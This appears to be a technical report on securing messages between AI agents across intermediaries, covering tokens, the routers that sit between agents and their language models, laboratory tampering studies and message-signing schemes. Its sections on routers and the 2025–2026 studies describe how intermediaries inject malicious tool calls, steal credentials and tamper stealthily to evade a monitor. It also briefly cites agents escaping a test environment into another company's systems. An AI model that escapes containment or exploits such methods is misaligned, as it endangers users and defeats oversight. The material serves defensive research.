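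At Tagus Travel, G could obtain such a token when B's order arrives, and C could pass it to the reservation system. The token would protect the price from then on, but it couldn't show whether B had already changed it. The draft forbids other organisations from accepting the token. It also warns that an attacker can replay one. A program can refuse a transaction identifier it has seen before, but this is difficult when several copies of the program share no memory. A replacement token must not permit more than the old one.

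Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, applies this system to agents without adding a new kind of token.

A transaction token also doesn't prove which program sent it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues point to work on *workload identity* for that, which gives each running program its own credentials. Drafts from the IETF's WIMSE group describe how a program can prove its identity with mutual TLS, signed web requests or special proof tokens.

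To cross from one organisation to another, B can use the method that Schwenkschuster and colleagues call *chaining*. Suppose B's company and Tagus Travel have separate login servers:

1. B finds the address of Tagus Travel's login server.
2. B's own login server exchanges the token from A for a signed *authorisation grant* addressed to Tagus Travel's server.
3. B presents the grant to that server, which checks the signature and applies its own policy.
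4. Tagus Travel's server gives B an access token for C.

The grant is itself a bearer token, so the draft suggests giving it a short lifetime, allowing it to be used only once and checking who presents it. It also recommends addressing each grant to only one server, so that a recipient can't present it to another company. Tagus Travel's server should not issue refresh tokens, because B could use them to get new access tokens after Ana has logged out.

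Both servers may add, remove or change information about the request. This is often useful, since Ana may have different account names at the two companies and Tagus Travel doesn't need to know everything in B's internal token. But C may never learn that A was involved, because the draft doesn't define how servers must represent the information they pass on.

Chaining is further along than most of this work. The IETF has approved Schwenkschuster and colleagues' draft, which in August was waiting for final editing before publication as a Proposed Standard. An IETF notice reports many implementations, including version 26.5 of the open-source login server Keycloak. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (O'Dell, 2026) proposes a way to combine chaining with transaction tokens. According to DeCock, B's login server would remove internal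 details before it issued the grant, and the transaction token would never leave the company.

Another adopted draft, on Client ID Metadata Documents, covers how the calling program is identified. At present, someone may have to register B separately at every partner's login server. Under the draft, B's identifier is a web address where any login server can find B's details and public keys. MCP already recommends this method. Like a registry's domain check, it proves only who controls an address.

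### AGNTCY's permissions for individual tasks

According to AGNTCY's August 2026 account, its task-based access control currently attaches permissions to an agent rather than to a particular task. If B may create bookings, it may do so for any client and any task. An administrator can list the tools an agent may call, such as `gmail_find_email`, and require a person's approval for some of them. AGNTCY's software checks these rules on every call, so a change can take effect on the next call without waiting for the agent's token to expire.

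AGNTCY also gives an example of a token for a single task, which includes the A2A task identifier, a chain of actors, a key fingerprint and permission to restart one particular service. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet. They would work better for approvals during a task than for the first request, because C creates the task identifier only after B's first message arrives.

Most of the checks also have to wait until an agent calls a tool through MCP, because an A2A request has no field like the tool name in an MCP request. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which B would declare the skill, actions and resources it intends to use. C could then refuse a forbidden request before starting work. Because B could declare something false, the declaration may restrict what C would otherwise allow but not expand it, and C must still check its own actions.

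AGNTCY argues for narrower permissions by citing the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The example is only partly convincing, because the agents began by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which no token would have stopped. Narrower permissions could still have limited what they could do with any credentials they found afterwards.

### Why organisations must trust each other's token issuers

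When Tagus Travel's login server accepts a grant about Ana, it relies on B's login server having identified her correctly and checked B's authority. An attacker who controls B's login server can sign a grant for any of that server's users, and the signature will be valid. Tagus Travel can limit the damage by accepting grants only for certain users and small purchases, but it can't tell from the grant itself that the information is false.

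Longer chains have more issuers. If A's company also has its own login server, that server vouches for Ana to B's server, which then vouches for her to Tagus Travel's. C receives only the last server's token. Each login server can change the information before passing it on, so the issuers are intermediaries too.

Checking where a token came from is easy to get wrong, even for a large company. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* cites a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login system, in which a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from.

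Companies usually establish trust by exchanging public keys and agreeing on what each server may vouch for. If each of 50 companies wanted a direct agreement with every other, they would need 1,225 agreements. A shared login provider would reduce that number, but every company would then depend on the same provider, which could also see who does business with whom.

Agents that find each other through a registry may have no agreement with each other. If B discovers C while planning Ana's trip, C's login server has no basis for accepting a grant from B's. B can still book the room through its own business account, but not on Ana's authority.

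## Intermediaries that read or change messages: what studies have measured

The tokens in the previous section limit what an agent may do for Ana, but most of them don't protect the content of a message from the parties that carry it. How much that matters depends on how often intermediaries misbehave and how much harm they do. The best evidence from real services concerns model routers, which sit between an agent and its language model. The evidence on messages between agents comes from laboratory tests in which the researchers did the tampering.

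### Why a model router can change an agent's actions

To use a model router, a user enters its address in the agent's settings. The agent's TLS connection then ends at the router, as it would at a gateway, so the router can read or change the traffic without breaking any encryption. People use routers for ordinary reasons, such as having one account for many models, paying less, or reaching a provider that doesn't serve their country.

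A model's reply often contains a *tool call*, structured data that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a command to run on the user's computer. The agent's software runs the command without checking that the model wrote it. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about the main study of routers, reports that no major provider signs its tool calls. None of the four agent programs in that study checked replies for changes either. A router can therefore replace one command with another, and the reply still looks valid.

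Routers can also form chains. In the post's example, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The reseller gets it from a wholesaler, who sends the traffic through the commercial router OpenRouter, which passes it to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller and can't see the rest of the path, but every party on the path can read and change the traffic.

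### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from web shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. For each router, they opened an account and ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment. The agent worked on ordinary programming tasks and executed every tool call the router returned, while the environment recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious cases.

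The researchers also sent their own secrets through the routers. These included login keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, set up so the researchers would notice if anyone used them, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a tool call with a malicious one | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under hidden conditions | 0 | 2 |
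| Led to the use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Led to the emptying of the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The nine routers in the first row are probably an undercount. Liu and colleagues counted a router only if it inserted an attacker-controlled command or software package. One router started doing this only after 50 requests. Another did it only when the user had turned off confirmations and the project was written in Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, and other routers may have had conditions that the researchers never met.

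It is harder to say who used the stolen keys. If somebody uses a key after it has passed through a router, the router's operator is the obvious suspect, but a service further along the chain could also have used it.

The sample covers the low-priced end of the market, and most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Most of the free ones run one of two open-source programs, sub2api or new-api. Liu and colleagues did not test invitation-only routers or those that companies run for their own staff. Only one of the 28 paid routers was bad, which is too few to establish whether paid routers are safer than free ones.

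### Honest routers as targets

Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues examined how an honest operator's traffic can reach people who might misuse it. In one, they leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) with GPT-5.4, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The researchers couldn't always tell whether the key had been used by a router operator, an unrelated person or somebody deeper in a chain.

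In the other, they set up badly protected routers on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, these decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, and other people later built them into routes that real agents used. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking anybody, so a malicious operator in the researchers' position could have inserted a command. The users in these sessions had signed up with some other router and could not tell where their traffic went.

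A company that runs its own router avoids the resellers but still has to protect the router. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, where it could read every request and response. A separate flaw let any logged-in LiteLLM user make the router send its provider keys to an address they chose, until the project released fixes in August. *InferD* (2026) describes a decoy that imitated LiteLLM. Three sources sent it 601 requests containing code meant to collect credentials from the machine.

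### What happens when a changed reply reaches an agent

A changed reply does harm only if the agent acts on it. Liu and colleagues sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and almost all the calls arrived in a form the programs accepted. The test didn't show whether the programs would run the calls, since a permission prompt could still have blocked them.

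In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how changed replies affect coding agents. They recorded agents working on three real bug reports, then replayed the replies, changing one in each run. Everything else stayed the same, so they could attribute any difference to the change. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, leaking private data and installing tampered packages, and tried each on all three tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. The crudest change replaced the whole reply. In the subtlest, a model generated a new reply whose text led naturally to the malicious call.

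Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of these calls in any of the ten permission settings that Fu and colleagues tried. One setting was a Claude Code planning mode that is supposed to be read-only. The restriction is an instruction to the model, so the software still ran a call that the router had inserted after the model finished. Some of the other settings had a model review actions automatically, which didn't help because the review requests went through the same router.

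A careful person might have done better, but the researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which the user approves each action, because they wanted to measure automatic behaviour. They also used only three tasks and ran each combination once. Still, zero out of 1,200 is unlikely to be luck. Users would have had little reason for suspicion, because the agent's task completion rate fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

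In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is for a developer who checks the result to detect a router's changes to a model's reply. Their router altered only the part of the reply that triggers an action, then had the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. They ran it on new-api, one of the two programs behind most of the free routers in the earlier study, and tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

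In one experiment the models fixed bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, and the router added a security hole to their fixes. The resulting code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% without tampering. It passed the ordinary tests in 51.7% of runs, compared with about 60% for fixes without tampering. A developer would therefore have seen slightly more test failures than usual, but no sign of an attack. In a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the ordinary tests contained the weakness.

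The Django result comes from only 60 runs. The researchers used 12 of their 18 bugs, the ones where they could reliably insert the change. The exercises are better evidence on this point because they included 100 problems for each model.

Luo and colleagues also tested agents on tasks outside programming, using a benchmark called ASB. Changed replies redirected the agents in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for malicious instructions in the agent's input. The researchers call this comparison uneven, because an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas the router changes the reply after the model has written it. For the same reason, a newer or better-behaved model wouldn't prevent the change, though it might detect the problem on a later turn.

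### Defences on the user's side

A user can restrict which commands an agent may run. Liu and colleagues built a gate that lets an agent download only from permitted domains and install only permitted packages. It blocked all 1,000 malicious commands in their test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones. But the samples were artificial, and every attack the researchers designed to evade the gate got through, including those that placed hostile code on a permitted domain.

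Fu and colleagues tested a similar list on their 400 malicious calls, and it stopped only 31% to 44% of them. The difference probably comes from the samples. A list of domains and packages can help block a suspicious download, but it can't detect a bug that the router has written into a file.

Another approach is to look for suspicious tool calls. Liu and colleagues' software scored each call on features such as risky commands. It caught 89.0% of simple attacks and about half of the disguised ones, with false alarms on 6.7% of harmless calls. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the simple attacks and almost none of those that swapped one package name for another. Luo and colleagues had even less success detecting their own changes. Their best detector, which looks for improbable text, caught 30% in the programming exercises and 9% in Django.

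A second model can also review each call if it has its own connection to a provider. In Fu and colleagues' tests, such reviewers stopped between 39% and 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the model and the type of change. Between 9% and 53% of the calls they blocked were harmless, so some reviewers would interrupt a developer constantly.

Liu and colleagues' third defence was a log of every request and reply. After an incident, the log helps a user work out which secrets passed through a particular router, but it does not prevent incidents.

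None of these measures can prove that the model wrote a given tool call. That would require the provider to sign its replies or the router to run in sealed hardware, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes. Until one of these is in place, it is sensible to connect directly to the provider where possible and to keep confirmations on when using somebody else's router.

### How far the router evidence applies to messages between agents

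All of this concerns the path between an agent and its model, not the path between two agents. Ana's assistant could use a dubious router for its model and still connect directly to B, or connect directly to its model and reach B through a dubious intermediary.

The technical opportunity is the same on both paths, because gateway G can also read and change the messages that pass through it. Someone who can rewrite a tool call could also rewrite a booking.

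A router can also affect messages between agents without handling them. Suppose B asks its model to choose a hotel, and B's router changes the reply. B will then send C the wrong order over an encrypted connection with a valid token. C's checks will succeed because the order comes from B. A full list of the parties that can influence Ana's trip would therefore include any routers that A, B and C use, even though none of them appears in the A2A exchange.

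The frequency of misconduct is much less likely to carry over. Cheap resold access attracts people who profit from stolen keys, and its buyers often know nothing about the seller. A gateway in front of C usually belongs to C's own company or to a supplier under contract, either of which has far more to lose. There seems to be no comparable survey of A2A gateways or message brokers, so any figure for them would be a guess.

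The effect of a change may differ too. A coding agent runs a tool call from its own model more or less automatically, but an agent that receives a message from another agent first has to interpret it, and may find it odd or check it against other information. The laboratory studies measure how often a changed message succeeds despite this.

### Laboratory tampering in 2025

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called *Agent-in-the-Middle*. The attacker intercepts messages sent to one agent, the victim, but cannot control the agents themselves or other messages. The attacker uses a language model that reads each intercepted message, assesses how well its earlier attempts worked and writes new instructions for the victim. The victim's answers then influence the other agents.

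The researchers built teams of agents with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and normally used GPT-4o for every agent, including the attacker. The teams answered biology and physics exam questions or wrote short programs. In one version of the attack, the attacker tried to make the team give a wrong answer or write a program with an extra function that scanned the user's files. In the other, it tried to make the team refuse the task.

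The experiments used four arrangements of agents. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, agents discuss the task in small groups and report to a parent. In a complete structure, every agent talks to every other agent, and in a random structure, the connections vary from task to task.

On programming tasks, the attacker got the extra function into at least 73% of programs in every structure. On exam questions, the attack succeeded 77% to 93% of the time in chains, where agents after the victim don't hear from those before it, and 41% to 73% in other structures. He and colleagues suggest that agents accept an extra function easily because the program still does its job, while a wrong answer is easier to notice. Making the team refuse was easier still in most cases, with success rates from 64% to 99%.

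The attack's success depended heavily on the victim's position. In AutoGen's complete structure, the attack on biology questions succeeded 43.9% of the time when the attacker intercepted messages to the second speaker, and 95.3% of the time when it intercepted messages to the third and last speaker. The attack also worked better when the attacker used a stronger model than its victims.

He and colleagues then tried the attack on two existing software-writing systems. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the attack succeeded in at least 75% of cases whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, it never worked on the agents that play the chief executive and the product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases on the two that take part in the coding. The researchers attribute the lower success rates in ChatDev to its specifying the goal and expected output of each phase. This is only one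 system, but it suggests that narrow rules about what a message may contain can limit the damage from a changed message.

Agent-in-the-Middle does little to avoid detection. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed an attack meant to go unnoticed, called MAST (Multi-round Adaptive Stealthy Tampering). They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to spread its changes over several rounds of conversation and to leave messages alone when a change would be too risky. Each altered message also had to stay close to the original in meaning and wording, according to two automatic measures. The agents and the monitor that checked messages for tampering both used the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

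The next table gives averages over the study's six sets of tasks. A higher stealth score means that the monitor noticed less.

| Structure | MAST: success | MAST: stealth | Agent-in-the-Middle: success | Agent-in-the-Middle: stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents discuss | 80% | 73% | 67% | 38% |
| Chain | 83% | 74% | 74% | 35% |
| Hierarchy | 85% | 74% | 61% | 35% |

The difference in stealth is large enough to take seriously, but the difference in success is less convincing. MAST selected its own goal for each task and could pick an achievable one, while Agent-in-the-Middle had a fixed goal. Yan and colleagues also averaged Agent-in-the-Middle's results over three levels of persuasiveness, two of which are weaker than the one He and colleagues normally used.

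Without the training, MAST succeeded in only 32% to 36% of cases. Removing the requirement to stay close to the original meaning raised success on some tasks but sharply reduced stealth.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Newer models could make these attacks more or less successful, since they may spot a strange message more often but also write better forgeries.

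### Newer tests with different results

In *MIRROR* (October 2026), Lun, Kolte and colleagues repeated Agent-in-the-Middle with Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. They rebuilt the attack from its description because the original code wasn't public. In AutoGen, the attack succeeded on every programming task in all four structures. In Camel, it succeeded on 16% to 59% of them. Against MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model from 2025, it succeeded on 90% of one set of programming tasks and 100% of another.

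The exam questions produced a stranger result. The 2025 figures in this table are averages of biology and physics.

| Structure | AutoGen, 2025 | AutoGen, 2026 | Camel, 2025 | Camel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.4% | 20.1% | 79.6% | 89.8% |
| Tree | 43.1% | 57.9% | 50.5% | 1.4% |
| Complete | 47.4% | 83.7% | 70.4% | 26.6% |
| Random | 46.2% | 78.2% | 56.8% | 3.1% |

The chain was AutoGen's weakest structure in 2025 and its strongest in 2026, while in Camel it was the weakest both times. The two studies differ in several ways. Lun and colleagues used a wider range of science questions, and their attacker rewrote messages instead of composing instructions for the victim. They describe the absolute success rates as only indicative. Even so, the reversal makes a general rule such as "chains are the most vulnerable" hard to defend, and an operator shouldn't rely on the arrangement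 of agents for protection.

Lun and colleagues also had a language model judge messages for tampering. The judge brought the attack's success close to zero, but in Camel it blocked as many as 44% of harmless outputs, and in the MetaGPT test it used 35 times as many tokens as an unprotected system.

Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, found much lower success rates. They used five open models, most of them recent but all fairly small. They corrupted one connection at a time by replacing its messages with false information, and counted an attack as successful if the team then failed a task it had previously got right. In a simulated customer service department, the average success rate was about 35% when the agents were connected in a chain and 10% when every agent could talk to every other. In debates between identical agents, it was 7% at most.

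Much of the gap is probably because Li and colleagues averaged over all the connections in a system, including unimportant ones, and because their attacker didn't adapt as the conversation went on. The damage varied widely between connections. In customer service, the most sensitive fifth accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

The difference between the customer service and debate results is the more useful finding for Ana's trip. In the debates, every agent had the original question and could check the others' claims against it. In customer service, one agent saw the customer's records and another knew the returns policy, so the supervisor had nothing to compare a false report with. Agent C is in the supervisor's position because everything it knows about Ana's request comes from B.

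None of these experiments involved agents from different companies that do business over A2A. The agents belonged to one team and worked on a shared task, which may have made them more trusting than a travel company's booking agent would be. But many harmful changes don't depend on trust. If G changes B's order for one room into an order for two, C receives a normal request and has no reason to object.

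### The odds of a bad intermediary on a longer path

Suppose a message passes through four intermediaries, and somebody has drawn each of them independently from a pool like the 428 routers. Nine of those changed tool calls, or 2.1%, so the chance that the path includes at least one such router is:

1 − (1 − 9/428)⁴ ≈ 8%

This leaves out routers that only stole secrets. If routers that stole keys are included, the number of bad routers is between 18 and 27. The exact number is unknown because the published totals don't show how many routers belong to more than one group. The chance that a path of four routers includes at least one bad one then rises to between 16% and 23%.

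The pool consists of cheap and free routers whose operators are mostly strangers to their users. An ordinary company normally picks its gateways and brokers from suppliers it can sue, so these figures don't describe its agents. The study also tested each router from the outside, together with any services behind it, so some of the nine may have passed on changes that another service made. If so, 2.1% is already the rate for a whole path, and the calculation counts some of the risk twice.

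The four intermediaries wouldn't be independent either. Resellers may buy from the same wholesaler, and many routers run the same software, so a single break-in like the one at LiteLLM can affect many of them on the same day. This has a limited effect on the chance that a path includes a bad router. If each intermediary has a 2.1% chance of being bad, the chance that a path of four includes at least one bad router is between 2.1%, if all four are always bad together, and 8.4%, if no two are ever bad at once.

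Independence matters far more to somebody who relies on several routes for safety. In Lun and colleagues' proposed defence, the sender transmits the same message over several routes, for example five, and the receiver accepts the version that a majority of them deliver. An attacker needs three of the five routes to get a false message accepted. This happens about once in 11,000 messages if each route has an independent 2.1% chance of being bad, but about once in 48 if all five depend on one provider with that same chance.

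Lun and colleagues therefore recommend that no single provider, region or organisation should carry a majority of the routes. This is hard to check because providers with different names may rent their equipment from the same company. The researchers ran all the routes in their tests over one shared system, so nobody yet knows how easily a company could find five separate routes.

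## Signing and encrypting messages across several hops

If the sender signs a message, the receiver can detect a change even when every intermediary on the path is dishonest, so nobody has to find five independent routes. But the signature has to cover more than the text of the request and still verify after the harmless changes that honest gateways make.

### What the signature has to cover

Suppose agent A already knows agent C and sends it a task through C's gateway, G. If A signs only the words "Book one room, 12 to 15 May, at most €600", G can't raise the price limit, but it can still misuse the signed words in other ways.

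| What A leaves out of the signature | What an intermediary can then do |
|---|---|
| The content | Alteration: change €600 to €900 |
| The sender's name | Present the message as coming from another agent that shares the same company key |
| The intended receiver | Redirection: deliver the order to a different hotel's agent, which also accepts it |
| The task identifier | Splicing: move A's "yes, go ahead" from a €20 upgrade to a €400 one |
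| The time | Hold the order back and deliver it weeks later |
| A single-use number | Replay: deliver the order twice, so that C books two rooms |

C has to store every single-use number it accepts, but the time in each message limits how long. If C rejects messages more than five minutes old, it can delete each number after five minutes. At 100 messages a second, that means storing about 30,000 numbers. The number also lets A retry safely. If A gets no reply, it sends the same signed message again, and C recognises the number and repeats its earlier answer instead of booking a second room.

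Two of these items are hard to supply in A2A. A's first message can't contain C's task identifier, so A has to use the message's own identifier instead. On Ana's trip, A also can't name C as the receiver, because B chooses the hotel later. If A leaves the receiver open, B can give the same signed request to two hotels, and the single-use number will be new to both. A could sign a second message naming C after B has chosen, but this would add a round trip.

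### Why honest gateways break signatures

Suppose A signs this message, shortened here:

```
{"to":"https://agents.tagus.example/a2a","text":"Book one room","nonce":"n-5521"}
```

G reads the JSON to apply its rules, adds a tracing number and writes the message out again:

```
{"nonce":"n-5521","text":"Book one room","to":"https://agents.tagus.example/a2a","trace":"9f3c"}
```

The order's content is the same but its bytes have changed, so C's check fails just as it would if G had tampered with the price. An operator who gets these false alarms every day will probably turn the check off. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, name this rewriting of JSON as a basic obstacle to signing messages that pass through several agents.

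A2A already uses canonical form for Agent Cards. Using it for messages would keep a signature valid when the fields are reordered, but adding the tracing number would still break the signature because it is a new field.

One fix is to agree on which fields the signature covers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes this for traffic between programs and language models. The provider or a trusted gateway signs a statement that ties the reply to the request, and the client chooses whether the statement covers the whole request, everything except certain named fields, or only certain named fields. With the last option, the statement also covers which named fields were absent. A's signature could follow the same rule. If A named "insurance" as a protected field and left it out of the order, G couldn't add insurance without invalidating the signature.

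The other fix is to split the message. A puts the order in an inner part, which intermediaries forward unchanged, byte for byte, and they add their tracing and routing data outside it. Budzyn and colleagues recommend doing this with CBOR, a compact binary alternative to JSON, in a signed envelope called COSE. A COSE envelope has a protected header, which the signature covers, and an unprotected header, which anybody can change. C must act only on the signed part. If its software also takes instructions from the unsigned part, G can write a different order there without invalidating the signature.

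### Signing web requests

HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an internet standard from 2024, apply the same idea to web requests. The sender lists the parts it wants to protect and builds a short text from them:

```
"@method": POST
"@target-uri": https://agents.tagus.example/a2a
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@target-uri" "content-digest");created=1777629600;nonce="n-5521";keyid="a-key-1"
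```

A signs this text and sends the signature in a header, along with the list of signed parts. G can add other headers without invalidating the signature. Unlike a DPoP proof, the signature also protects the body, through the hash in the third line. But that hash covers the body's exact bytes, so verification fails if G reorders the JSON. It also fails if G rewrites the address and C doesn't know the public address A used.

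The standard leaves each application to choose which parts of a message to sign. C therefore needs its own list of required parts, because a signature that covers only the word "POST" is valid but gives almost no protection. A server can also sign its response together with parts of the request, so that A can check which request the response answers.

### What happened to signed email

Email has had the same problem since 2007, when the signature standard DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) appeared. The sender's mail server signs the body and some of the headers, and the receiver fetches the public key from the sender's DNS records. DKIM can tolerate changes in spacing, but a mailing list breaks the signature if it adds its name to the subject line or a footer to the text. The receiver may then treat a legitimate message as a forgery.

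In 2019 the IETF published ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) as an experimental fix. Before a forwarder changes a message, it checks the original signature. It then records the result and signs that record together with the changed message. Later forwarders add their own records. The receiver can see that the DKIM check succeeded when the message reached the mailing list, even though it fails now.

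A forwarder can invent a message and falsely record that it passed the check. According to Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026), a valid chain records what the forwarders reported but doesn't prove that any of them is trustworthy. Receivers had to work out which forwarders to trust, and Red Sift's *IETF calls for end of ARC experiment* attributes ARC's failure to the lack of an internet-wide reputation system.

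ARC's formal status is still unsettled. In April, Adams and Levine's *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (2026) proposed ending the experiment and using its lessons in a successor, DKIM2. Earlier in the year, Seth (2026) had argued on the working group's mailing list that DKIM2 itself should retire ARC. The group's chair has since also proposed waiting for DKIM2, according to Suped, and ARC was still an experimental standard in late November. Early drafts of DKIM2 have forwarders record how to undo their changes, so that a receiver can rebuild the original message and check its signature.

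Guan's design for language models includes a mechanism similar to ARC. A gateway that rewrites a request signs a receipt containing hashes of the request before and after the change. The client can check that the receipts form an unbroken chain, but not that the changes were reasonable, and it has to decide whose receipts to accept. A company can make that decision for its own gateways and those of a few partners, but agents that meet through a registry would be in much the same position as ARC's receivers.

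### Encrypting messages for one agent or a group

Every gateway on the path can read a signed message unless the sender also encrypts it for the agents that should read it. This is fairly simple with two agents, because each can use the other's public key to agree on a secret without revealing it to any relay. ANP makes these public keys available through its agents' identifiers. Zou and colleagues describe its architecture as having one layer for identity and encrypted communication, and separate layers for negotiating a protocol and for the application. Someone who replaces the public key on an agent's website could still read messages meant for that agent.

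Encrypting messages for a group is harder because its members change. SLIM, AGNTCY's messaging system, uses Messaging Layer Security (MLS, RFC 9420), a standard for encrypted group chats. MLS arranges the members as the leaves of a binary tree. Each member holds the secrets on the path from its own leaf to the root, and the group derives its common key from the root. To replace its keys, a member creates new secrets along its path and encrypts each one for the neighbouring branch at that level. In a full tree with n members, this takes about log₂ n encryptions instead of one for each of the other n − 1 members, so a group of 1,000 agents needs about 10 instead of 999.

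When the group removes an agent, the remaining members switch to a key that the removed agent can't compute. That agent keeps what it has already read but can't read new messages. Members sign their messages and encrypt each one with a key that receivers delete after use, so receivers can't decrypt a replayed copy.

If A, B and C formed such a group, B and C could both read Ana's original request with A's signature on it, while the relays in between could read nothing. MLS can't stop a member from misusing what it learns from the conversation.

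### Records and proofs for longer chains

Zou and colleagues' *InterSAGE* (August 2026) adds a signed record of what each agent did. Each agent has an identity card that separately identifies its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs. The agent writes its actions to a log where each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing one entry alters all the later hashes. It signs the log with a key that the operating system's kernel protects. If B changed Ana's €600 to €900, B's log would be evidence that it had done so.

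That evidence would come after the booking, and it depends on the kernel. B's operator controls the machine, so they could presumably tamper with the kernel and sign a false log.

Budzyn and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange focus more on proof at the time of the request. In their design, each agent adds a proof to the signed envelope, so the message grows at every hop. It grows faster with signatures that resist quantum computers. One standard type takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common type today, so five signatures would add 12 to 23 kilobytes instead of 320 bytes. The extra data would hardly affect a hotel booking between two data centres, but it might affect a drone on a weak radio link.

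The proofs can be *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that hidden data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. For example, B could prove to a gateway that its order is below Ana's limit without showing the order. Budzyn and colleagues suggest proofs that also verify the previous agent's proof, which would stop the envelope from growing. They acknowledge that such proofs are slow to create, and that an invented or malicious result will pass if it satisfies the rule. They describe an architecture but give no measurements.

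### Results that arrive in pieces

A2A agents can send a long result as a stream of pieces. A label on each piece tells the client whether to add it to the earlier ones and whether it is the last. Lotfi and colleagues list the lack of protection for these pieces among their eleven findings and classify it as tampering. If C sends five hotel offers one by one, G can drop the cheapest, and the list will still look complete when the last piece arrives. Signing each piece separately wouldn't expose this, because the remaining four signatures would still be valid.

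Guan solves the problem for language-model responses by linking the pieces in a chain of hashes. In simplified form, with H as the hash function:

h₀ = H(request)
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(i, pieceᵢ))

The sender signs the final value, hₙ. If an intermediary drops, adds or reorders a piece, the client computes a different value. If the stream stops early, the signature never arrives. Because the chain starts with the request, nobody can attach the answer to a different request.

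A client that waits for the final signature loses much of the benefit of streaming, but an agent that doesn't wait may run the first command before the last piece arrives. Guan therefore allows signed checkpoints along the way. These work only if no gateway has changed or regrouped the pieces; otherwise the client has to wait for the end of the stream. A2A has no comparable feature, although an extension could add one.

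### Replies signed by the model provider

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning, and Google attaches signatures to Gemini 3's reasoning and tool calls. The provider's servers check these signatures when the client sends the material back with the next request, but users can't check them. A dishonest router could therefore change a tool call on its way to the agent and restore the original on the way back, after the agent has run the wrong command.

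Luo and colleagues designed a scheme in which a gateway on the provider's side signs the session, the turn, a hash of the request and a hash of what they call the *execution contract*. The contract consists of the tool calls in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. The signature doesn't cover the surrounding prose, so a router can reformat the prose without causing an alarm.

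In tests on real router software, the program rejected every tampered reply and no honest ones. But the honest replies had only reordered fields and different spacing. Luo and colleagues didn't test stream reassembly or conversion between providers' formats, which real routers also perform.

A router can remove a signature, so the user's program has to know in advance that a provider signs its messages and which key it uses. The program can fetch this information directly from the provider's website, or its developer can build it in. The program then treats a missing signature as an attack. This gives little protection if the router's operator also supplies the program.

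The user still has to trust the provider and the program, and the unsigned prose is still open to changes. This is a bigger gap for agents than for programmers, because B's message to C may be ordinary text, which a router could rewrite unless B's model sends it through a tool call. The scheme also needs the providers to take part. In the experiments, the researchers ran the signing gateway themselves.

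### Routers in sealed hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, from June 2026, describes a router called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider. It handles readable traffic only inside an *enclave*, a part of the processor whose memory the rest of the computer can't read or change. The hardware computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs the hash. The user's software compares it with the hash of a published program the user has inspected, and sends the request only if the two match. The enclave then forwards requests and replies unchanged, and only to addresses fixed in its program. Accounts and billing are handled outside the enclave.

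The user no longer has to trust the router's operator, but does have to trust several others:

- The maker of the hardware must have built an enclave that keeps its secrets.
- Whoever inspected the program must have found any flaws in it. The program has only 851 lines, and when the researchers planted ten flaws, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. A malicious author would probably hide them better.
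- The certificate authorities must be honest, because the enclave identifies the provider by an ordinary certificate.
- The provider itself must be honest, since it reads the request and writes the reply.

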